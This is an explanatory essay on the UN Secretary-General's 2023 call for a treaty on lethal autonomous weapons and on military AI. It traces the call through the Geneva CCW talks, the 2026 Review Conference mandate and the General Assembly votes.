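# The UN Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace on AI and autonomous weapons

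## What the brief asks for

*A New Agenda for Peace* is a policy brief in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposes twelve actions to prevent wars and reduce the harm they do. It is dated 3 July 2023, and Guterres presented it on 20 July. It is the ninth of eleven briefs he issued as input to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024. The title echoes *An Agenda for Peace*, a 1992 report by an earlier Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. That report appeared when the end of the Cold War had made agreement in the Security Council unusually easy, and Guterres writes that this period is over.

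The brief is not binding, because a Secretary-General cannot make law for states. Guterres offers his recommendations only "for the consideration of Member States". Any legal or political weight has to come from the states, through a treaty or through texts such as the Pact for the Future, which they adopted at the summit.

The actions begin with the elimination of nuclear weapons and end with reform of the Security Council and other UN bodies. Those in between mostly deal with diplomacy, development, climate, the position of women, small arms and peacekeeping. Action 11, on the "weaponization of emerging domains", covers autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence, along with cyberspace, outer space and biological risks. Of the document's 89 paragraphs, one (75) is about autonomous weapons and another (76) is about AI. The recommendation on autonomous weapons is the only one under Action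 11 with a date.

### The terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses this definition, and the US military has a nearly identical one, but states have never agreed on a legal definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure something like heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the system compares the reading with a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. A match triggers the strike, so the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This process does not require AI, and landmines, for example, work this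 way.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to call off attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol added to an existing treaty, and binds only the states that join it.

"Human control" roughly means the judgement and the ability to intervene that people must keep when they use a weapon, but states disagree about how much is enough. The United States, in a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It argues that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a machine recommends may control the weapon completely but exercise almost no judgement. If so, a treaty that bans only weapons without human control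 could still allow strikes that involve almost no human judgement.

### Paragraph 75, clause by clause

Guterres opens the paragraph by warning that fully autonomous weapons may strain or erode existing law. He then condemns machines that have "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement" as morally repugnant and politically unacceptable, and says that international law should prohibit them. He said much the same at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2018 and in a message to the Geneva talks in March 2019. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the brief as a strengthening of his earlier calls.

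The recommendation is a single sentence that leaves much open. It begins by citing "the progress made in multilateral negotiations". States had been holding talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. But Guterres names no forum, so a treaty negotiated elsewhere would also meet his request. Under Action 12, he complains that some disarmament institutions have been deadlocked for more than two decades.

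Guterres wants states to conclude a legally binding instrument, not just a political declaration or a code of conduct. It should prohibit lethal systems that operate "without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law. It should also "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". This second phrase omits the word "lethal", so the regulations would also cover weapons that only destroy equipment.

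Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation a two-tier approach. News reports often shorten it to a ban, as in Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), whose headline has Guterres calling for a "global ban on 'killer robots'". This leaves out the autonomous weapons that would be regulated instead. The mistake is easy to make because the heading over paragraph 75 is "Prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", and Guterres uses similar language in his speeches. In May 2025 he told a UN meeting that such weapons have no place in our world.

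*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and three protocols of the 1980 treaty as precedents for this structure. The protocol on landmines, for example, bans some mines and requires armies to mark and fence the areas where they lay others. For autonomous weapons, Bruun found several competing ways to divide the tiers, including two that fit Guterres's sentence. One puts outright prohibitions in the upper tier and limits and duties in the lower tier. Another bans "fully" autonomous weapons and restricts "partially" autonomous ones.

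### One test or two

The wording does not make clear whether the ban covers only lethal systems that both lack human control and have no lawful use, or any lethal system that meets either condition.

The combined test is the better grammatical reading, because "and which" adds a condition to systems that Guterres has already described. But his moral claim earlier in the paragraph supports the other reading, because he condemns killing without human involvement and makes no exception for lawful killing. A policy paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also supports that reading. It describes a broad range of countries as agreeing, by early 2023, to prohibit systems that do not allow sufficient human control, with no second condition.

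Three weapons show how much the choice of reading matters. The first is the Phalanx gun on warships, which detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself, faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. A sailor supervises it and can stop it, so it has human oversight, and shooting down a missile at sea is lawful. The ban therefore doesn't cover it on either reading, and it falls in the regulated tier.

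HARPY is an Israeli munition that flies over a designated area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, classes it as fully autonomous and notes that its users need not know beforehand where the radar is. It is therefore under no human control once it is in the air, unless the decision to launch counts as control. Yet it appears to have lawful uses, since an enemy's military radar is a legitimate target and will very probably remain one throughout the flight. At an exercise Bruun ran in Stockholm in January 2024, most of the invited experts tolerated a similar hypothetical weapon, which hunted tanks for two hours with no communication link, provided no civilians were in the area. HARPY would be banned under the list of two classes but only regulated under the combined test.

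Some lawyers would dispute the premise that HARPY can be lawful. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object the weapon selects, so a commander cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon. If a machine may not complete the verification, HARPY also fails the legality test, and both readings ban it. A proposal from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, goes further, saying that lethal systems that select and kill without meaningful human control can never comply with the law. On that view, any weapon that fails the control test also fails the legality test. The tolerance at Bruun's exercise, where most participants were specialists in humanitarian law, suggests that this view is far from generally accepted.

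The remaining case is a drone that picks out people by sensor profile, such as body heat and outline, and attacks with nobody confirming the choice. The list of two classes bans it. Under the combined test, whether it is banned depends on whether it has any lawful use. A soldier in a trench is a lawful target until he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile pre-set profiles with the variety of human behaviour in war. Bruun's experts disagreed over whether such weapons could ever target people. The question may already be practical. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone to attack militias autonomously, though Perrin notes that the manufacturer rejects this finding.

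### Where the ICRC would draw the line

Since May 2021 the ICRC has proposed a ban based on different criteria. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's likely examples of unpredictable weapons include some swarms and systems that incorporate machine learning.

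Any other autonomous weapon would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars or warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Its user would have to limit its operating time, area and number of strikes, and remain able to supervise it and switch it off as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

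| Weapon | Human control or oversight | Lawful use | Combined test | Two classes | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence gun | Yes | Yes | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |
| Radar-hunting munition | None after launch | Probably, away from civilians | Regulate | Ban | Regulate, if predictable |
| Drone that selects people | None | Disputed | Ban only if it has no lawful use | Ban | Ban |

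The ICRC's tests are easier to apply, because an inspector can ask what a weapon aims at and whether its behaviour is predictable without first deciding how much control is enough. Guterres moved towards these tests in October 2023, when he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be predicted", as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports. Paragraph 75 seems best read as a political request that left the drafting to states.

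### Whether a treaty would add anything

One objection to a treaty is that a weapon nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful, so banning it is unnecessary. The objection is strongest against the combined test, which would ban only weapons that are already illegal. The United States holds that existing humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework", and Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded India and Russia as also holding that existing law is sufficient. The United States adds that new bans could slow the development of precise "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. It has proposed two-tier draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, though it derives both tiers from existing law.

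The ICRC agrees that current law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, including some autonomous ones, but says that states differ over what limits the law implies for autonomous weapons and that a treaty would codify a common understanding. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), by the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, makes the same case for clarifying the law and also argues for strengthening it. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British organisation Article 36, stresses that new rules are also needed to address ethical concerns.

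Bruun's exercise gives the reply some support, because the experts disagreed even when given the same rules and the same imaginary weapons. More than half would never allow an autonomous attack on a vehicle that is a target only because of its current use, such as a pick-up truck serving an army; others thought it depended on the circumstances. Many held that few technical features, if any, are unlawful in themselves. General rules evidently leave a lot undecided, mostly about where, when and against what a weapon may operate. The case for a treaty is therefore stronger for the regulated tier, which most news reports leave out, than for the ban.

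### Paragraph 76: artificial intelligence

Autonomous weapons can work without AI, and armies use AI for much besides weapons, including software that advises commanders. Guterres therefore treats AI separately, and his requests are looser. He asks governments to "urgently" develop national strategies for the responsible design, development and use of AI, consistent with humanitarian and human rights law. He asks for "norms, rules and principles" on military AI, developed through a multilateral process that also engages industry, academia and civil society. He also asks states to agree on a global framework to regulate and strengthen oversight of data-driven technology, including AI, in counter-terrorism. He sets no deadline for any of the three and does not ask for a treaty on military AI.

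Guterres's most ambitious idea is the "possible creation of a new global body" to reduce the risks of AI to peace and security while using its benefits for development. He mentions it in the text above the recommendations, but not in the list itself. He suggests that states consider the experience of three institutions: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and has no regulatory power. He does not choose between these models, although an AI body like the IAEA would be very different from one like the IPCC. The General Assembly has since created AI bodies of its own.

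### What "by 2026" means

Concluding a treaty means finishing negotiations and adopting the text. The treaty enters into force later, once enough states have ratified it, so Guterres was not asking for a treaty in operation by 2026. The deadline itself is less clear. Taken strictly, "by 2026" means before 1 January 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* reproduces a passage from the October 2023 appeal that repeats the phrase without explaining it, saying states should launch negotiations and "conclude such negotiations by 2026". Perrin takes this to mean the end of the year. Guterres evidently came to treat 2026 as still open, because in August 2026 he and Spoljaric wrote that "this year must mark a turning point", though by then they were asking for negotiations to begin.

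The brief gives no reason for the date. One plausible explanation is the calendar of the Geneva treaty, whose parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years and had last held one in December 2021. The Geneva expert group's three-year mandate, which SIPRI dates to 2024–26, also fits, but states agreed on it only after the brief had appeared. In their August 2026 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called the Review Conference due that November the clearest path to a decision to negotiate. Even on the looser reading of the date, a decision then would leave only weeks to agree on a treaty.

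## The attempt to negotiate a treaty by consensus in Geneva

Guterres named no forum for the treaty he wanted, but in 2023 states were working on autonomous weapons in detail only in Geneva, where they had discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with general provisions and separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. It has five protocols, so one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The fourth bans blinding lasers, and the fifth, adopted in 2003, covers explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells.

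To make a protocol, the parties first agree on a mandate, either at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference. A Group of Governmental Experts then drafts a text. Despite its name, the Group is a meeting of diplomats and their advisers, open to every party. Another meeting of the parties then adopts the protocol. Each step requires consensus, so any of the 128 parties can stop it by objecting. Procedural decisions also require consensus, so a single state can hold up a meeting by rejecting its agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW was once an aspiration and has become a condition for doing anything.

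### The mandate and the chair's draft

In November 2023, four months after the brief appeared, the parties gave the Group a new mandate. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026) for the Group's last sessions repeats the instruction to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group was therefore assembling parts that states might later put into a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, rather than negotiating a treaty itself. The parties could presumably agree on this vague wording because it committed neither side on the question that divided them. The Group met formally for 30 days over three years and had to report to the Review Conference in November 2026.

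The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with a definition and a restatement of humanitarian law. The third part contains the two tiers of prohibition and regulation. The last two parts cover precautions before deployment, such as legal reviews and realistic testing, and accountability.

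The upper tier prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits aiming any lethal autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one where its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States may not make, buy or transfer weapons that have no lawful use, except the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

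The lower tier covers the weapons that remain. Their use requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that joins the American word to the one most other states prefer. Five measures spell out what this involves:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard" to ethics;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
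- no significant change to the mission by the system itself, for example through machine learning during the operation;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism;
- a defined perimeter, and use against "military objects" only.

The draft has "shall" or "prohibited" for most of the upper tier but only "should" for these five measures.

The draft adopts only half of Guterres's test for a ban. It prohibits weapons that have no lawful use, but it does not prohibit a weapon solely for lacking human control. HARPY, the munition that targets radars, would stay legal if it has lawful uses. So would a drone that picks out soldiers by body heat, although the advice to attack only military objects would count against it. The draft has no equivalent of the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Nearly everything in the upper tier is already law, so anything the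 draft would add is in the lower tier.

Many states were nonetheless ready to negotiate. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that Brazil told the Group in September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries held this view, including 66 CCW parties by Stop Killer Robots' count.

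### How the text shrank in September 2026

The Group's final session began on 31 August 2026. On the last day, 4 September, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the talks might produce nothing. The Group adopted a report, but with a weaker text.

On 26 September, *The Washington Post* described that last day, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, and InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) relay its account. The talks were closed to civil society observers, and the UN cameras were off. Over about 15 hours, American and Russian diplomats made one change after another, which one participant called "death by a thousand paper cuts". Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many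 people as the others brought, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a weapon system | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| What the system can do | Identify, select and engage a target | The same, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Performance | "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | Deleted |
| Ethics | States take ethical considerations into account | Deleted |
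| Targets that AI identifies | A human reviews them before the strike | Deleted |

The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December draft, so the chair must have added them during 2026, and they lasted a few months at most. All three deletions come from the part of the text that went beyond existing law. According to Tan, the deleted wording also resembles provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had ordered the department to revise in June 2026. If so, the United States was removing from an international text safeguards that its own armed forces had already accepted. It may simply have wanted to avoid new commitments while it rewrote the directive.

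The first two rows of the table concern the definition, where the effect is less clear. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains that "functionally integrated" limited the definition to components a weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside the definition, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target, each could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute, and states might then have to put it through a legal review. The chair maintained that the new words mean the same as the old ones. The addition about loss of life, by contrast, seems to narrow the definition by leaving out weapons that can only destroy equipment, which Guterres also wanted states to regulate.

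Sari still calls the report a "significant diplomatic breakthrough", and the Dutch government took the same view, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). This view has some merit, because for the first time all 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, had accepted a set of elements for an instrument. But the report was not binding, and the Review Conference still had to decide what to do with it.

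### What the two sides want

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia prefer open-ended "discussions" to negotiations, and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol. Both argue that existing law is enough, and Israel has added that autonomy can help armies obey it. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes Russia and the United States as also wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

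India takes the same legal view but did not vote against a General Assembly resolution in October 2026 that called for negotiations. The five states that did were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

China was not among the five either, and its position is the least clear. Since 2018 it has favoured a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must be lethal, involve no human at any stage, be impossible to stop once launched, strike indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban without restricting its own programmes. That support is little indication of whether it would accept rules for the lower tier.

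Supporters answer that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges. More than 100 states took this view, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Supporters also argue that the matter is urgent. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador. Stop Killer Robots said states should reject any mandate for less than a protocol, such as guidelines, as a waste of resources.

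A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the opponents could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. They did not, which suggests they expect a treaty to affect them anyway. Allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations with certain weapons, and a rule that most states accept tends to become the standard for judging the rest. The supporters also have reason to tolerate a forum where their opponents hold a veto, since a treaty without the main producers would leave out many of the weapons it is meant to control.

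### Rival mandates, and a quarrel over who may speak

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most demanding mandate. It provided for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). It included no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements from September. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the ICRC, welcomed the proposal.

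Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, published a compromise on 23 October. It kept the protocol but allowed two years to negotiate it, with 15 days of talks each year. States disagreed about the legal form of the outcome at least as much as about the timetable. Britain, France and Germany suggested a mandate that left the outcome's legal status open, and the United States suggested a five-year process with no binding result.

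Before the parties could debate any of this, Russia demanded new limits on observers, the organisations that attend without being parties. Two annual meetings on existing protocols, on 12 and 13 November, ended without adopting their agendas because Russia had made its consent conditional on those limits. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. It complained that the EU had "continued to abuse its status" to politicise the discussion. It wanted all observers to speak in one slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted the slot to end as soon as any party reported a breach.

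Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany objected that it would take powers away from the conference president. The United States also disliked Russia's conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not acting together on everything.

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda. The dispute forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Such a delay favours those who are content with no decision. The conference had only five days, and the time it spent on observers' speaking rights left less for the mandate.

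Support for a treaty was still broad. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research lists 130, but that figure is a general tally of national positions. A clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan, while only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

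*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last two days. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which advocates for international law, and he openly wants a treaty. The news agencies agree with him on the outcome and on Russia's part in it, but the exact sequence of drafts comes from his account.

| Draft | Verb | What the Group would produce |
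|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
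| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate | An instrument |

The draft's purpose narrowed as its status weakened. By Thursday evening, it described an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This reflected the position of states that see no gap in the law, although the mandate was supposed to fill one. On Friday, the term "framework protocol" confused delegates because the CCW is itself a framework and already has protocols.

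During the night the supporters gave up one point after another to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement. By 2:00 the text no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding, so they had already conceded the treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. An hour and a half later both terms were gone, and the conference ended before 5:00.

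Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States equally. Both had worked to weaken the text, in September and again that week, but by his own account Russia made the final objections. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) also attributes the weakening to Russia. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text, because Russia's objections meant that Washington never had to reveal its position.

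### What the mandate leaves open

The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be binding, prohibit anything, or add to existing law. A later meeting of the parties must adopt the instrument, and any state can block it there.

It is debatable how much the change of verb matters. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later that work produced a treaty. The noun matters more, because the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention. But a mandate for an "instrument" can still lead to a treaty. Protocol V began as a mandate to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and the parties turned it into binding law within a year.

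The precedent depended on goodwill, however, and a stronger mandate would not have guaranteed a treaty either. CCW parties spent years negotiating over cluster munitions and gave up in 2011 without agreeing on a protocol. The main obstacle will be the same in 2028 as in 2026: states that do not want binding rules can veto them. In November the supporters mostly lost leverage. An explicit mandate for a protocol would have put the burden on Russia and the United States to explain a failure to produce one. Without that mandate, the supporters must first win agreement that there should be a protocol.

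The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that the deal showed multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be half full or half empty, given Guterres's hope for a binding deal that year. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment is fair to a point, since the talks continue, have an end date, and still include the opponents of new law.

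Campaigners considered the outcome a failure. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch found the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". The ICRC did not get the mandate it had wanted to negotiate a binding treaty quickly.

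The critics are right that the Geneva talks did not deliver what Guterres asked for. He wanted a finished treaty, and three years of work produced a non-binding report and permission to keep drafting. The more optimistic verdict depends on Russia and the United States changing their minds by 2028, and nothing they did in Geneva suggests that they will. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) states its practical conclusion in the headline, "We must take the issue elsewhere."

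## The General Assembly's votes and the Secretary-General's campaign

The obvious alternative to Geneva is the UN General Assembly in New York. All 193 UN members belong to it, including more than 60 that have not joined the CCW, and no state has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the votes cast. The Assembly cannot make law, and Computer Weekly notes that only Security Council resolutions are binding. But the Assembly can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty and let that conference decide by vote.

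The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from reaching consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3.

### The yearly resolutions

Austria and a group of other states have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the Assembly every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on it in October or November, and then the full Assembly votes, usually in December.

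| Text | For | Against | What it led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | No new process |
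| First Committee text, October 2026 | 163 | 5: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A call for negotiations |

Eleven states abstained on the first resolution, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and asked Guterres to collect views on how to deal with them. His report appeared on 6 August 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) counts 58 submissions on behalf of more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. Forty-seven of the 58 supported some form of prohibition or regulation.

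States disagreed more about which forum to use. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) describes one camp that wanted to keep the subject within the CCW and another that wanted to work towards a treaty elsewhere, for example in the Assembly. Guterres leaned cautiously towards the second camp. He called the Assembly "a venue for inclusive discussions", which stops short of proposing negotiations there.

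*Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a commentary on the report, urged the sponsors to respond with a resolution that would start negotiations. They settled for consultations, which were the first talks on the subject in New York to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The talks, held over two days in May 2025, were informal, so states could not adopt anything. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, saw agreement emerging on the two-tier approach. But in an interview carried by Global Issues, she said "we are not yet negotiating" and called that a problem.

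Stop Killer Robots then asked states to meet in New York again and pass a resolution setting the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. In its December 2025 resolution, the Assembly expressed appreciation for the consultations but did not schedule more or set that goal. It asked the CCW parties to finish their work. The Assembly had opened a second track in 2024 and let it lapse a year later, presumably because the sponsors did not want to compete with the Geneva expert group in the last year of its mandate.

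Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the First Committee's count for 2026. The full Assembly may have since approved the text. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported on 4 December that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology from the same committee. In 2025 the Assembly voted on more than 60 of the committee's texts in a single meeting, so it may have voted on autonomous weapons the same day as the Chinese resolution, but Xinhua does not mention such a vote. The Assembly did not adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons until 22 December 2023.

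Few states have opposed the resolutions, but some have changed their votes. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two texts. In 2025 it also changed its vote on a related resolution about military AI, and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its fear of "a global governance regime". India opposed the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024, and it has not voted against one since. China abstained every year from 2023 to 2025. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the 15 abstentions in 2024, which also included Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. These six countries are either fighting Russia or close to the war, and may have been reluctant to endorse limits on weapons they might need. Only Poland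 abstained again in 2025.

### What a vote in favour means

A state could support these resolutions and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a treaty in August 2026, but 164 had voted for the 2025 resolution, so at least 34 of those votes came from states that had not asked for a treaty.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) refers to negotiations twice. In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledges but does not endorse Guterres's calls to start negotiating a binding two-tier instrument, using the word "noting". Later it asks the CCW parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", but it sets no date for these negotiations and does not specify that they should produce a treaty.

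The rest of the text is similarly accommodating. The Assembly reaffirms the existing legal rule that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" but does not call for a ban on weapons without human control. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians, an argument that opponents of new rules often make. It cites Guterres's remark that the work in Geneva is "moving in the right direction", which suits governments that want to keep the subject there.

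The October 2026 text went further by calling for negotiations, but it did not mandate them. By contrast, when the Assembly decided in December 2016 that states should negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, it convened a conference and set the dates. Three weeks after the 2026 committee vote, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons were still seeking a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

### What the Pact for the Future left out

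The Pact for the Future was the first real test of Guterres's request. Its chapter on peace, *International peace and security*, contains the sentence "We take note of the New Agenda for Peace." In UN usage, "taking note" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The passages on weapons and AI come under Action 27, on new technologies.

| Subject | The brief, July 2023 | The Pact, September 2024 |
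|---|---|---|
| Task | Conclude a treaty | "Advance with urgency discussions" with the aim of developing an instrument |
| Legal form | Legally binding | "Without prejudging its nature" |
| Content | Prohibit some systems, regulate all others | Recognise that humanitarian law continues to apply |
| Forum | Not specified | Existing intergovernmental processes |
| Date | By 2026 | None |
| Military AI | Develop "norms, rules and principles" | "Continue to assess" risks and opportunities |

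The Pact kept the New Agenda's urgency but dropped almost everything that would have made it possible to check whether states had complied. It was meant to be acceptable to every government, so it ended up with the same phrase about not prejudging the instrument's nature that was already in the mandate of the expert group, where every government has a veto. On military AI, leaders replaced a request to write rules with a promise to keep studying the subject.

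### How Guterres's request changed

Guterres held to his 2026 deadline for about two years. He made a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric of the ICRC in October 2023, repeated the brief's recommendation almost word for word in his August 2024 report, and was still calling for rules by 2026 when the New York consultations opened in May 2025. The report described the weapons to be banned as those that lack human control "and that cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law. It omitted the brief's comma before "and", which slightly favours the narrower reading of the ban.

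When Guterres and Spoljaric appealed again on 25 August 2026, they asked only for negotiations to begin. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls* describes the appeal as renewing a "deadline-driven push", but a finished treaty in 2026 was no longer realistic. The warnings had also become more severe. In 2024 Guterres had called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line that states must not cross, and in the new appeal he and Spoljaric wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing it. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the UN disarmament office's Geneva branch, said Guterres had urged governments not to wait for an atrocity before acting.

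On 16 November, in a video message to the Review Conference, the Secretary-General asked delegates to move towards negotiating, but they could not agree to do so. Over three years, his request had weakened from finishing a treaty to starting negotiations, and then to moving towards them. He never stopped calling for legally binding rules, and UN News quotes him as still wanting "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

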